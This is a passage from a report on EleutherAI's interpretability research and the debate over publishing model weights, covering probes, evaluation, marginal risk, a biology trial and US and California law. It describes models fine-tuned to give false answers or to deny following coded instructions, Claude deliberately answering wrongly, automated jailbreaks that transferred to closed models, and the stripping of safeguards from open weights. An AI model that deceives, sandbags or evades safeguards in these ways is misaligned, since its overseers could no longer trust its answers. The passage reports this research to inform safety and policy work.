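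Some of the most important results since then have been warnings. In 2025 Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose, of EleutherAI's interpretability team, reported that autoencoders trained from different random starting points can learn different features. An auditor who finds no "deception" feature might therefore have found one by training the autoencoder from a different starting point. The result also makes it harder to argue that the features are the model's own units of thought.

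Chance also affects the models themselves. In 2025 EleutherAI and outside collaborators published a study of fifty pretraining runs in the Pythia family to see how much results vary between runs. Rivière and Trott (2025) found that the components most responsible for distinguishing a word's meanings sit in different layers in different runs. A finding from a single model may therefore depend partly on chance differences in how that model's training began.

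### Models trained to give wrong answers

In its behavioural research, EleutherAI studies whether a model is reporting what it knows or giving the kind of answer that training has favoured. This will matter more if models come to know things that people cannot check. In 2021, researchers set out the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, which is to find a pattern inside the model that tracks the truth even when the model's answer does not.

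To test methods for finding out what a model knows, researchers need a model that gives wrong answers to questions the researchers can answer correctly. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues made 96 such models for *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (2023) by fine-tuning each of eight models separately on each of 12 sets of questions. Six of the eight were Pythia models, and the other two were the 7-billion-weight versions of Llama 2 and Mistral.

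A quirky model answers correctly when the name in the prompt is Alice and makes a systematic mistake when it is Bob. In the addition task, the mistake is to add one to the first digit of every sum, so with Bob in the prompt the model accepts 21 + 34 = 65 and rejects 21 + 34 = 55.

Mallen and colleagues then trained probes on the models' internal numbers. A probe multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the results to score how likely a statement is to be true. They trained the probes only on easy questions with Alice's name and tested them on hard questions with Bob's. This imitates a situation in which people can check easy answers but have to rely on the model for hard ones.

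They scored each probe by its AUROC, the chance that it rates a random true statement above a random false one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. They then worked out how much of the gap between an untruthful and a truthful baseline the probe had closed:

share recovered = (probe − untruthful baseline) / (truthful baseline − untruthful baseline)

On hard questions, the baselines had average AUROCs of 0.53 and 0.87. The best kind of probe recovered 75% of the gap between them, reaching about 0.79. When it did not have to generalize from easy to hard questions, it recovered 89%. Probes usually worked best in the middle layers, where the model's representation of the truth depended less on whether Bob's name was in the prompt.

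Mallen and colleagues also built a detector that needs no examples of false answers. It learns the usual pattern of probe scores across all layers for Alice's easy questions and flags departures from it. Given one hard question with Alice's name and one with Bob's, it rated Bob's as more anomalous 95% of the time.

The results show that a model can keep a usable record of the truth while giving false answers, but not that a probe would catch a model that had learned to deceive on its own. Mallen and colleagues installed Bob's errors with light fine-tuning, which probably left most of the knowledge from pretraining in place, and narrow fine-tuning can leave unusually clear traces. Probing methods that used no labels would be the most useful where nobody knows the right answers, but they did much worse when trained on every kind of question, recovering 15% and 36% of the gap.

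### Shared tests, and what they can measure

All of this research depends on measuring models in comparable ways. In her statement to the US Senate, *EleutherAI on AI, Innovation, and the Open Source Ecosystem*, Biderman complained that the same model gets different scores on the same test in different papers. The cause is often a detail that the papers leave out.

Two labs may report different multiple-choice scores for the same model if one adds the log probabilities of each answer's tokens and the other averages them, and neither rule is obviously wrong. For example, a model might assign a probability of 0.5 to each token of a two-token answer and 0.6 to each token of a four-token answer. Adding the logarithms gives −1.4 for the short answer and −2.0 for the long one, so the short answer ranks higher. Averaging them per token gives −0.7 and −0.5, so the long answer ranks higher.

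EleutherAI's Language Model Evaluation Harness puts the prompts, scoring rules and worked examples into public code, so anyone can run the same test on another model or look up exactly how someone obtained a score. According to EleutherAI's *Independent AI Research, Done in the Open*, the harness powers Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard and has become the standard tool for testing open models. Comparisons with closed models are still difficult, because many scoring rules need the probability of every token in an answer, which a company's service may not provide.

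Sharing code does not fix a flawed test. Two labs can get the same score even when it is inflated because the model saw the questions in training. A test also stops being useful once every strong model gets nearly full marks. Safety tests may also mostly measure general ability. *Safetywashing* (2024) compared safety tests across dozens of models and found that many scores closely tracked the models' capabilities and training compute. A company could therefore train a bigger model and advertise its higher "safety" score without having done any safety work.

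The EvalEval Coalition, which EleutherAI founded with Hugging Face and the University of Edinburgh and introduced on its blog in June 2025, addresses part of this problem. Its members build shared infrastructure for evaluation, and EleutherAI also studies when tests stop being useful and how labs should report results so that others can compare them. This should make results easier to trust. Whether a test of honesty measures honesty is a separate scientific problem, and the quirky models come closer to solving it because their makers know which answers are false.

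### What outside groups have done with published weights

Several outside groups have built on this kind of experiment. *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025) describes a model trained to play a game like Taboo, giving hints about a secret word without ever saying it. The word appeared neither in the prompt nor in the training text, so the model had to infer it. The researchers recovered the word by reading the model's internal activations with a logit lens and a sparse autoencoder, which is possible only with the weights. This is good evidence that the internal methods work, but the researchers also recovered the word by prompting alone, so an outsider without the weights might have found it too.

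The case for open weights is stronger where researchers test the interpretability tools themselves. According to Biderman, Khan and colleagues, Heap and colleagues (2025) found that sparse autoencoders produce plausible-looking features even for a model with random weights, which has learned nothing. Researchers could not have discovered this through a service that only returns answers from a finished model. The finding matters for anyone who plans to audit a model with sparse autoencoders, because some of what looks like the model's understanding may come from patterns in the text or from the person reading the features.

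*Split Personality Training* (2026) took up the question raised by the earlier work on quirky models. Its method trains a second personality inside the model to report what the model knows, instead of training a separate probe. The resulting explanations could be easier to read than a probe's score, but people would have to decide whether to believe them.

Nobody seems to have counted how much safety research uses open models. EleutherAI reports more than 100 million downloads of its models and more than 200 papers of its own, but neither figure measures this. A single automated system can download a model thousands of times, and many of the papers are about other subjects. The examples show that some safety research needs published weights, but not what share of it does.

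### Do the findings hold for stronger models?

Pythia's largest model, which EleutherAI described in a 2023 paper, has 12 billion weights and was never trained as an assistant. The leading models in 2026 are far more capable and have extensive further training to hold conversations, reason and use tools. A sceptic can fairly ask whether research on Pythia reveals anything about them.

Pythia's results give the sceptic some support. A researcher who had only the models below 2.8 billion weights would have concluded that word frequency hardly affects accuracy. EleutherAI also tried to predict which passages a large model would memorise, using smaller models and partly trained copies of the large one. The partly trained copies did better, but EleutherAI judged the method inadequate, and the problem is still open. Methods can also fail to transfer for reasons other than size. The logit lens worked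 on GPT-2 but failed on GPT-Neo, which has a similar design and is not much larger.

Other findings have held up across model sizes. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) tracked the groups of components that carry out particular tasks through 300 billion tokens of training, in models with 70 million to 2.8 billion weights. The overall mechanisms stayed consistent, even though the individual components carrying them out kept changing. This suggests that a general account of how models do something is more likely to transfer than a claim about a particular neuron. But even the largest model in the study was tiny by the standards of 2026.

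Methods have transferred better than specific findings. Anthropic's researchers have used sparse autoencoders on Claude. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both built probes into the systems that screen their models for misuse, according to *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026*. Anthropic's probes read every layer and are meant to detect requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Google DeepMind's read one middle layer and are meant to detect cyberattacks, where known tricks for evading safeguards still succeed more than 1% of the time. Academics were using probes on language models years before EleutherAI existed, so open labs cannot claim all the credit. Both systems look for dangerous requests, which is a different task from catching a model that is trying to mislead its developer.

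Researchers cannot use Pythia to study some behaviour. Assistants probably learn to flatter users partly because people rate agreeable answers highly, and Pythia was never trained on such ratings. Studying this requires models whose developers have published copies from both before and after that training. Two preprints from October 2026, *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* and *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, use such models to look for where in training sycophancy begins. Researchers who want the strongest downloadable model, such as Kimi K3, usually have to work without its training history. EleutherAI's Deep Ignorance project, which removes hazardous text before pretraining, needed control over the whole training process.

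Closed labs can study both the strongest models and their full history. Anthropic has tested lie-detection methods on Claude models that its customers use. In one test, Claude Sonnet 3.7 gave wrong answers to multiple-choice questions when the prompt suggested that the user would misuse the right ones. An outsider could have noticed the wrong answers but could not have examined the model's internals for signs of the right ones.

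Anthropic also fine-tuned models to lie for some of its tests, including one that follows a coded instruction and denies doing so. Like EleutherAI, it needs to know which statements are lies in order to judge a lie detector, and the easiest way to know is to train a model to lie. Internal access lets Anthropic test a more realistic model, but the lies may not be more realistic. Outside researchers can rerun the quirky-model experiments and look for errors, as they did with Pythia's result on memorisation. They can repeat Anthropic's internal measurements on Claude only if Anthropic gives them access.

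## 2023 and 2024: the arguments for and against releasing weights

Before 2023, mostly researchers argued over whether to publish weights. Meta brought the argument to a much wider public. Early that year it offered the weights of its language model LLaMA to researchers, approving requests case by case. About a week later someone leaked them, and soon anyone could download them. In July 2023 Meta released the weights of Llama 2 itself, under a licence that let almost any business build on the model. The main exceptions were companies with more than 700 million monthly users and developers who wanted to train other language models on Llama 2's outputs.

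In *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) estimate that the largest Llama 2 model cost between $1.7 million and $3.4 million to train, while anyone could run it on rented chips for about $4 an hour. Someone who could never have afforded to train such a model could spend about $16 to run it for four hours without Meta knowing.

Governments took up the question within months. A December 2023 policy brief from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, noted that a US executive order had asked officials for a report on open models, that EU negotiators appeared to have exempted many of them from parts of the AI Act, and that Britain's new AI Safety Institute planned to examine them. The Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together companies and civil society groups, advised developers not to release the weights of the most capable models. The US report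 came out in 2024. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) says the report found that the evidence did not yet justify restrictions.

### The case against release

Seger was the lead author of the paper, which came from the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research group that studies AI policy. She and her colleagues thought that open release had done substantial good so far and that existing models probably could not cause the most extreme harms, so they did not object to Llama 2. They worried about models that might appear soon and help someone develop a biological weapon or attack a power grid. They argued that for some of those models, the risks of release would outweigh the benefits, at least at first.

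Opponents of releasing weights argue mainly that a developer cannot undo a release. If Anthropic finds a dangerous flaw in a model it hosts, it can change the model or switch it off. A company that has published weights can take down its download page, but people keep their copies and can pass them on. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) adds that the copies spread across borders, so one country's decision to allow a release affects all the others.

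After releasing the weights, the developer also can't see how people use the model on their own computers. A company that hosts its model can notice an account that keeps asking about nerve agents and close it. Some people run open models through commercial hosts, which could watch for abuse on the developer's behalf, but anyone who wants to hide misuse can avoid them.

Finally, people who hold the weights can remove the safeguards, and Seger and colleagues knew of no method that reliably prevented this. Developers have since tried to build safeguards in from the start of training. Removing safeguards takes some skill, but Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that one skilled team can do it and republish the model for people who lack that skill. Some of those people still can't run the largest models, which require expensive computers.

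Closed models have weak safeguards too. EleutherAI's director, Biderman, told the US Senate that the filters on popular commercial models were much better at making the models look safe than at making them safe. Researchers have also removed a closed model's safeguards through its developer's fine-tuning service. A closed model is therefore not necessarily harmless, but the two kinds of release still differ because the company behind a closed model can fix the weakness and block the people who exploited it.

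### Staged and vetted access

Seger and colleagues wanted developers to look for ways to get the benefits of release with less risk. A developer can host a model for a small group of users, watch what they do with it, and then let in more people. OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 had followed a similar plan. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) describes a version in which the developer finally publishes the weights if it is confident by then that they pose little risk to society.

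The hosted period also helps the developer decide whether to release the weights at all. If it has to keep adding safeguards to stop misuse of the hosted model, it should expect the same misuse after release, when users can remove those safeguards.

Safety researchers need more access than a chat interface gives them, and Seger and colleagues discuss two ways to provide it. One is a service that lets vetted researchers fine-tune a model and examine its internals while the weights stay on the developer's computers. The other is a gated download, in which the developer checks who someone is before giving them a copy, perhaps with a hidden mark that would identify the source of a leak. Gated downloads can easily fail, as LLaMA's did. A model's weights usually take up less than 256 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary portable drive, and leaked copies cannot be recovered even if a hidden mark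 identifies the leaker.

Developers can also pay members of the public to report safety problems. OpenAI tried this with ChatGPT, offering $20,000 in prizes, and received more than 1,500 submissions. The company said few of them revealed problems its own testers had missed.

All these arrangements let the developer decide who gets access. A company could favour friendly auditors or turn down a study likely to embarrass it. Outside researchers may not know what to ask for, because they know less about the model than the developer does. Seger and colleagues suggest that an independent body could allocate access instead. That would help with favouritism, but researchers would still have to ask permission, which they do not need with a downloaded model.

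Z.ai, the Chinese company behind the GLM models, provides a more recent example of staged release. It wrote Tse and colleagues' framework with the safety organisation Concordia AI. Tse and colleagues report that vetted security partners tested GLM-5.3 first, other users then got hosted access, and Z.ai published the weights only after it had finished its safety evaluations. Z.ai is describing its own conduct, but the example suggests that waiting is practical for an open-weight company. Waiting reduces risk only if the company would have cancelled or changed the release after a bad result, because it cannot take the weights back once it has published them.

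### Which benefits need the newest models

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) made the fullest academic case for releasing weights. Its 25 authors include Biderman and a colleague from EleutherAI, and people from Meta, Hugging Face and the Open Source Initiative, so several had an interest in the answer. They are nevertheless careful to state the limits of the benefits.

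A developer could keep its best model closed and release the weights of older ones, so it is important to know which benefits would remain despite the delay.

Most of the benefit of outside scrutiny would be lost if developers released only older models, because an audit of an old model misses whatever has changed in the new one that millions of people use. Vetted auditors can do some of this work on a closed model, but Biderman complained that companies regularly suspended the accounts of researchers who tested their models' limits. Published weights also let journalists and members of groups that a model treats badly look for problems that its developer never considered.

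Reproducible research benefits from continued access to older models. Closed developers regularly retire models, and outside researchers can then no longer repeat experiments on them, but a downloaded model stays the same for as long as someone keeps the file. Some studies also need a model without safety filters. One group used such a model to simulate online behavior, including abuse that most closed models would have refused to write.

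Research on abilities that appear only in the largest models is an exception. In 2023 Seger and colleagues thought interpretability researchers had little use for those models, because their methods were too demanding to run on them. That view is out of date, because Anthropic now uses sparse autoencoders, an interpretability method, on Claude. Scientists who use AI as a tool also want the best model available. In 2022 Google built Minerva, a model for mathematics, and did not let outside mathematicians use it. Biderman told the Senate that academics who had helped Google build a second system on top of it lost access when the project ended. EleutherAI then built an open model of the same kind.

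A business will use a downloadable model to bargain with OpenAI only if that model does the job about as well as OpenAI's. Kapoor and colleagues expect open weights to help competition among firms that build applications, but not among the few firms that supply chips and computing. Open developers also lack the records of user conversations that closed companies use to improve their models. Meta may have gained more than its rivals from Llama 2, because it could copy outsiders' improvements into its own products and hire people who already knew its tools.

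An older model is often enough for users who want to keep their data private. A hospital that wants to summarise patient records without sending them to another company needs only a model that summarises well and runs on the hospital's own computers.

Biderman argued that the people who deploy a model should be able to decide what is acceptable, because a developer cannot know in advance what every community will want. A drug clinic may want franker answers than a school. Speakers of a language that big companies neglect can fine-tune an open model to write it better. But the freedom that lets the clinic loosen a model's rules also lets someone else remove them, so a developer usually cannot offer local control without that risk.

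Of the benefits of open release, spreading power more widely suffers most from a delay. If the best AI brings great wealth or military strength, a two-year-old model gives everyone else little share of either. Even releasing the newest weights would have a limited effect. Someone who downloads Llama 2, for example, gets no vote on what Meta trains next. Seger and colleagues distinguish between helping more people to build AI, use it, profit from it and govern it, and they think that open release does most for the first and least for the last.

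A delay would therefore preserve much of the value for privacy, local control and research, but it would reduce scrutiny somewhat and do more to limit competition and the spread of power. It would not automatically make a release safe. Seger and colleagues define a "highly capable" model by what it can do, and a model that could help someone make a weapon does not lose that ability when a better one comes out. Waiting makes a release safer if people use the time to build defences.

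### Marginal risk, step by step

Kapoor and colleagues thought that people disagreed about misuse partly because they were answering different questions. A study might show that an open model can write a scam email but not measure how much this helps a scammer, who can already write one. They proposed that researchers measure marginal risk, the harm a release adds beyond what closed models and existing technology allow.

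Their method has six steps, which they adapted from the way computer security specialists analyse threats. They worked through two examples.

| Step | Finding flaws in software automatically | Faking sexual images of real people |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Say who might do what, and with what resources | Hackers, small groups or states looking for flaws to exploit | Individuals and online groups targeting acquaintances or public figures |
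| 2. Describe the risk without open models | Attackers already have automated tools, some of them free | People already used Photoshop and face-swapping; one bot made over 100,000 images |
| 3. Describe the existing defences | Defenders run similar tools first and pay outsiders to report flaws | Platforms can remove images, but the software is everywhere |
| 4. Find evidence of what open models add | No known case of attackers succeeding with one | Non-experts can make images of a chosen person; real victims exist |
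| 5. Ask how easily new defences could respond | AI also helps defenders, who have better access to their own systems | With difficulty, since many of these models run on a phone or laptop |
| 6. State the assumptions | Defenders keep up, and better models do not greatly favour attackers | Future safeguards will not affect models already released |
| Result in 2024 | Low marginal risk | Considerable marginal risk |

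Nobody can withdraw either kind of model after release, yet the results are very different. This difference is the best argument for the method, because it shows that general facts about open weights are not enough to judge how dangerous a release is.

Kapoor and colleagues also checked seven earlier studies of misuse against the six steps and found six of the studies incomplete. Those six could not, on their own, show that open models had added risk, though Kapoor and colleagues said this did not make them wrong. The gaps were also not evidence that the risk was small.

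### Applying the method to biological misuse

Biological weapons were a hard case in 2024. Language models could give accurate information about dangerous viruses, but so could the internet, and two early studies had found that models did not significantly improve people's access to the information they would need. Those studies tested planning and looking things up, but making a virus also takes practical skill. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) later reported a randomised trial in a real laboratory, which provides better evidence for working through the method.

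The threat here is a person with almost no laboratory experience who tries to make a virus from its known genetic sequence with help from a downloaded model. A trained biologist or a government programme would need a separate analysis because the gaps in their knowledge are different.

The existing risk is what a novice could do with the internet alone. Hong and colleagues recruited 153 novices, mostly undergraduates, and gave them up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in an equipped laboratory to attempt tasks that together imitated the work of making a virus. The researchers told participants what to achieve but not how. Of the 76 who had only the ordinary internet, five (6.6%) completed the three core tasks.

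Existing defences include checks by companies that sell synthetic DNA, and the difficulty of getting equipment and materials. The trial bypassed these by supplying a stocked laboratory. It also split the work into separate, partly simplified tasks. The chance that a novice could make a virus at home is therefore presumably much lower than 6.6%.

To find out what AI added, Hong and colleagues gave the other 77 participants the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Four of them (5.2%) completed the core tasks. The models were closed, but their safety classifiers were switched off, so they are a reasonable stand-in for open models of similar ability without working safeguards. Such models existed by the end of the trial. In August 2025 OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b scored 1.2 percentage points below the company's leading closed model on a test of practical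 biological knowledge, according to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026).

The study was too small to rule out a substantial effect from AI. There were only nine successes in total, and the 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the AI group's success rate to the internet-only group's runs from 0.24 to 2.62. If the true rate with the internet alone is 6.6%, the rate with AI could plausibly be anywhere from about 1.6% to 17%. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%. At the rates they observed, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

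Other results suggest the models helped somewhat. In the cell-culture task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Hong and colleagues also divided the tasks into 22 smaller stages and found that more of the AI group had completed 21 of them. In an analysis added after seeing the data, they combined all the tasks and estimated an improvement of about 1.4 times on a typical task, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. Participants in both groups still rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

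New defences could focus on the physical stages. Better checks on DNA orders would hinder an attacker whether the instructions came from an open model, a closed one or a textbook. Kapoor and colleagues also suspected that access to information was not the main barrier, and that later stages were the best places to intervene.

The last step is to state the assumptions, and here it helps to write out what an analyst would ideally estimate:

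added harm = (n₁ × p₁ − n₀ × p₀) × h

In this formula, n is the number of people who try, p is the chance that a given person succeeds, and h is the average harm from a success. The subscript 1 means with the model and 0 means without it. The trial gives rough estimates of p₁ and p₀ for novices doing simplified tasks. It gives no information about n, because Hong and colleagues paid people to take part. A helpful model might persuade more people to try. And if h is the harm from a pandemic, a change in p too small for any trial to detect could still be important.

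### Why the trial does not settle the question for 2026

The trial ended in August 2025, and most of it used models that are now more than a year old. Participants had access to GPT-5 only in the second half. In the DNA assembly task, the models often gave incorrect sequences and recommended the wrong materials. A later model that made fewer of these mistakes could help novices where these participants got stuck, and Hong and colleagues note that specialised biology models released since the trial do make fewer. People may also now be better at using AI than the participants, who had four hours of training. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case.

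Companies with detailed knowledge of their own models have been unsure of the risks too. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, says that several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. That is a reason for caution, but it does not show that the models would provide such help.

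The trial gives a reason to distrust predictions based on test scores. Experts and experienced forecasters had expected 27% of the AI group to succeed, about five times the actual figure, and the models already outscored experts on written biology tests. So a higher score in 2026 does not prove that a model would be much more useful in a laboratory, and someone would have to repeat the trial with the newer model to find out.

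### Small steps and old evidence

The best-known objection to measuring marginal risk is that a series of releases can each add little risk but together add a lot. *International AI Safety Report* (2025) compares this to the story of the frog that stays in slowly heating water. Suppose a developer accepts any release that raises the risk by less than 10%, and each new model raises it by 8% over the one before. Every release passes, but after nine the risk has doubled.

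Kapoor and colleagues' method can account for accumulated risk, because analysts can choose baselines other than the latest alternative, including hypothetical ones. A developer could compare its model both with what was available last month and with what was available in 2022, and the second comparison would show how much risk had risen since then. The developer would still have to decide how much total risk is too much. Tse and colleagues recommend that developers regularly review the cumulative trend as well as each release.

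A company that can choose its own baseline can make its release look harmless by comparing it with a rival's dangerous one. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) warns that if companies also count the models they expect from competitors, each can excuse its recklessness by pointing to the others. EleutherAI's 2021 argument that others would build large models anyway was partly of this kind. The comparison is fair when the rival model can already be downloaded, since withholding a similar one then prevents little, but it is much weaker when the rival model is only a prediction. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) found that developers were still using inconsistent baselines.

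Critics also object that the method relies on evidence of misuse, which usually arrives after a release, when it is too late to withdraw the weights. The low rating for automated flaw-finding in 2024 was based partly on the absence of known cases. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* said that accounts of criminals and others misusing AI in cyberattacks had become more frequent and detailed, though its summary does not separate open models from closed ones.

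In the method's defence, its last two steps require analysts to consider how defences will change and to state their assumptions about later models. Kapoor and colleagues also expected people to redo the analysis as models improved. This works well for a closed developer, which can act on a revised result. An open developer can only apply the lesson to its next model, so it needs a larger margin of safety the first time. Tse and colleagues reach roughly this conclusion, and would have open developers test what a well-resourced attacker could get from a model after modifying it, and set a lower limit on dangerous abilities than they would for a closed model.

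Even the critics have reasons to keep some form of the method. The 2025 report agrees that marginal risk helps keep restrictions in proportion, since without a baseline one could argue for restricting even encyclopaedias. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* also favours it for dangers that existed before AI, as long as analysts express the increase in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

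Kapoor and colleagues did not claim to offer a complete guide to releasing models. Their method cannot weigh risks against benefits or account for unforeseen dangers, and they deliberately left out the risk that an AI system might escape human control, the danger that most worried several of EleutherAI's founders. Tse and colleagues also left it out, arguing that there was no substantial evidence that publishing weights makes it worse.

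### How far the comparison with software holds

Supporters of release often point to the long record of success of open-source software. Linux, an operating system whose code anyone can read and change, competes with Microsoft's and Apple's. When programmers publish code, strangers find bugs and often send back fixes.

The comparison holds well for finding problems. Many reviewers notice things that one company's staff would miss, and they bring knowledge of other languages, professions and countries. Outside researchers used Pythia's checkpoints and data to correct EleutherAI's conclusion about memorisation. Ordinary bugs in the software around a model are also much like bugs in other software.

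The comparison with open-source software holds less well for fixing flaws than for finding them. A programmer can often fix a mistake in code completely by changing a few lines. Nobody can read a model's weights the way a programmer reads code, and a harmful tendency may come from millions of passages in the training data. Retraining may reduce the tendency without removing it.

Seger and colleagues use an earlier analysis by Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe to assess whether publishing something helps attackers or defenders more. The answer depends on whether each side could have got the information anyway and can use it, how many people will work on defences, whether good fixes exist, and whether the fixes reach everyone who needs them. Publishing software usually favours defenders, because attackers would have found many of the flaws anyway and a patch is easy to write and distribute. Seger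 and colleagues tentatively conclude that publishing highly capable models would favour defenders less, mainly because good fixes are scarce and hard to distribute.

Open-weight models differ most clearly from ordinary software in how updates reach users. A company that hosts a model can correct it for every user at once, but a company that has published the weights can only offer a new version and hope that people switch. Many people never install software updates either, but they usually have a reason to, because a security patch protects their own computer. A safety update to a model often removes an ability. People who want that ability will keep the old version, and so may a business that has spent months adapting it.

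Researchers also disagree about the risk of shared failures when many products depend on the same technology. In 2018, for example, researchers disclosed flaws in widely used processors that left a huge number of computers vulnerable at once. Kapoor and colleagues think open weights make such failures less likely with AI, because people can customise their models until they behave differently. Tse and colleagues worry that a flaw in one popular open model will spread to everything built on it. Either view can be right in a given case, depending on whether customisation changes the part of the model that contains the flaw.

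In 2023, researchers used open models, including Llama 2, to develop a way to generate prompts that got past the models' safeguards, and found that it also worked on GPT-4, Claude and Google's Bard. Public weights had helped outsiders expose a weakness in closed products, much as public code helps people find bugs. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could then strengthen their models for all their customers. Meta could improve its next model, but it could not change the copies of Llama 2 that people already had.

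## 2024 onward: what the law asks of open models

Nobody can recall published weights, so lawmakers have to decide before a release what to require of the developer. Neither California nor the European Union forbids developers to publish weights, and the US government first tolerated publication and then encouraged it. The laws mostly require documents and safety testing, and only for models whose training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) in a training run, exceeds a threshold.

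### Washington watches, then encourages

In October 2023 President Biden asked the Commerce Department to report on powerful models with downloadable weights. The department's telecommunications agency, NTIA, received 332 public comments and published its findings in July 2024 as *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*.

NTIA adopted a demanding test of marginal risk. A risk counted only if open weights made it worse than closed models did, if search engines and smaller models did not already create it, and if future releases would add to what people could already download. NTIA found little evidence that could meet this test. It wrote that no current model, open or closed, gave more help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons than the internet did. On cyberattacks, it thought that open models might help most with phishing in the near term, and that hackers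 who already had free tools might not switch.

It found too little evidence either to justify restricting open weights in 2024 or to rule out restrictions permanently. It also noted that US restrictions would not bind developers in other countries, and that some commenters thought the First Amendment protected the publication of weights.

NTIA recommended that the government collect evidence, compare it with thresholds set in advance, and restrict releases only if the risks grew large enough. Open models tend to match closed ones within months or years, so NTIA wanted officials to test the strongest closed models as an early warning and track how quickly open models caught up. This is a sensible answer to the complaint that evidence of misuse arrives only after a release. But NTIA admitted that the government could not yet monitor or respond to many of the risks, and until it could, developers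 would still decide whether to release their models.

The report also left out models with fewer than ten billion weights, including those people use to make sexual images of real people. Kapoor and colleagues had found considerable marginal risk from these models, so the most convincing evidence of harm from open models fell outside NTIA's remit.

The Trump administration was more enthusiastic about open models. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 described them as valuable for business, research and American influence abroad, left release decisions to developers, and promised to improve researchers' access to computing. Neither document placed any duty on developers. Khawam (2026) reports in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that in June 2026 the government used export controls to require Anthropic to get a licence before giving foreigners access to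 two closed models.

### Why open developers opposed SB 1047

California came closer to restricting releases with SB 1047, which State Senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024. The bill covered models that took more than 10²⁶ FLOP and more than $100 million of computing to train. In a June analysis, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) estimated that the FLOP threshold was about ten times the compute of the most advanced models then available. Developers would have had to assess whether a model could cause a "critical harm", such as mass deaths from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on infrastructure, and could not have released it if an unreasonable risk remained.

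The bill also required developers to be able to shut their models down. The California Chamber of Commerce complained that developers would have to build the shutdown ability into the models themselves. A developer can't shut down a copy on someone else's computer, so on that reading the bill would have made it impossible to publish the weights of any model it covered. The committee's June amendments largely answered this objection by limiting the duty to training, the developer's own model and any copies under its control, and by letting developers put the switch in their hardware.

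Open developers had a better case on modified copies. The June version of the bill required "reasonable assurance" that neither a model nor its copies would pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The original developer stayed responsible for a fine-tuned copy until someone else had used 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP to fine-tune it, which could be almost a third of the original training compute.

The Assembly committee itself doubted that a developer could guarantee safety across that range. It cited a leaked, unconfirmed figure of 13 trillion tokens for GPT-4's training, and OpenAI's guidance that fine-tuning starts to change a model's behaviour after 50 to 100 examples, or about 200,000 tokens. For a model of a given size, compute rises in proportion to tokens. Someone could therefore noticeably change a model with about one 65-millionth of its training compute, and the original developer would still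 be responsible for the result.

In August, Mozilla, EleutherAI, and Hugging Face (2024) told Wiener that the bill asked developers to certify outcomes they could not control. They wrote that the maker of a word processor cannot promise that nobody will use it to write a ransom note. This comparison does not address the concern of the bill's supporters, because a future model might tell a kidnapper how to carry out the crime, and a word processor does not. The three organizations' complaint about testing was stronger, because nobody knew which tests would give reasonable assurance about every modified copy of a model.

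They also warned that start-ups and universities would soon train models above the threshold. This was unlikely, because the $100 million minimum would have stayed in place however cheap computing became. EleutherAI could not afford to train a covered model, so the bill would have affected it mainly if a company such as Meta had decided not to publish one.

Whether that would have been a loss depends on the model. The bill was meant to prevent the release of a model that could help someone kill thousands of people and whose safeguards would not survive fine-tuning. But a developer might also have withheld a harmless model because it could not prove that every possible copy was safe. Supporters of SB 1047 worried more about dangerous models being released, while opponents worried more about harmless ones being withheld.

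Wiener amended the bill again on 15 August. Bustamante reports that he removed the penalty for perjury and the proposed state agency that would have adjusted the thresholds. Developers would also now have to take "reasonable care", a familiar legal standard, instead of giving reasonable assurance. Mozilla's *Statement on SB 1047* (2024) still warned of serious harm to open source as the bill went to Governor Gavin Newsom.

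Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September for a different reason. He objected that it singled out large, expensive models and ignored both smaller, specialised ones and the settings in which people use AI, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). Open developers welcomed the veto, but a law that followed his reasoning could cover small open models that SB 1047 would not have.

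### What California enacted instead

Exactly a year later Newsom signed SB 53, which keeps the threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP but requires much less of developers. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* notes that legislators dropped the shutdown duty. The enacted text, reproduced in the policy database AGORA as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), also does not ban releasing a risky model.

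A company with such a model and more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and summarise its risk assessments when it releases a model. Smaller developers of these models have to publish only basic facts, such as the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. Both must report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days of discovering them. Only the larger companies can be fined, up to $1 million per violation. Under the June version of SB 1047, a first violation could have cost a developer 10% of what it spent on the model, excluding labour, or about $10 million for the cheapest model covered.

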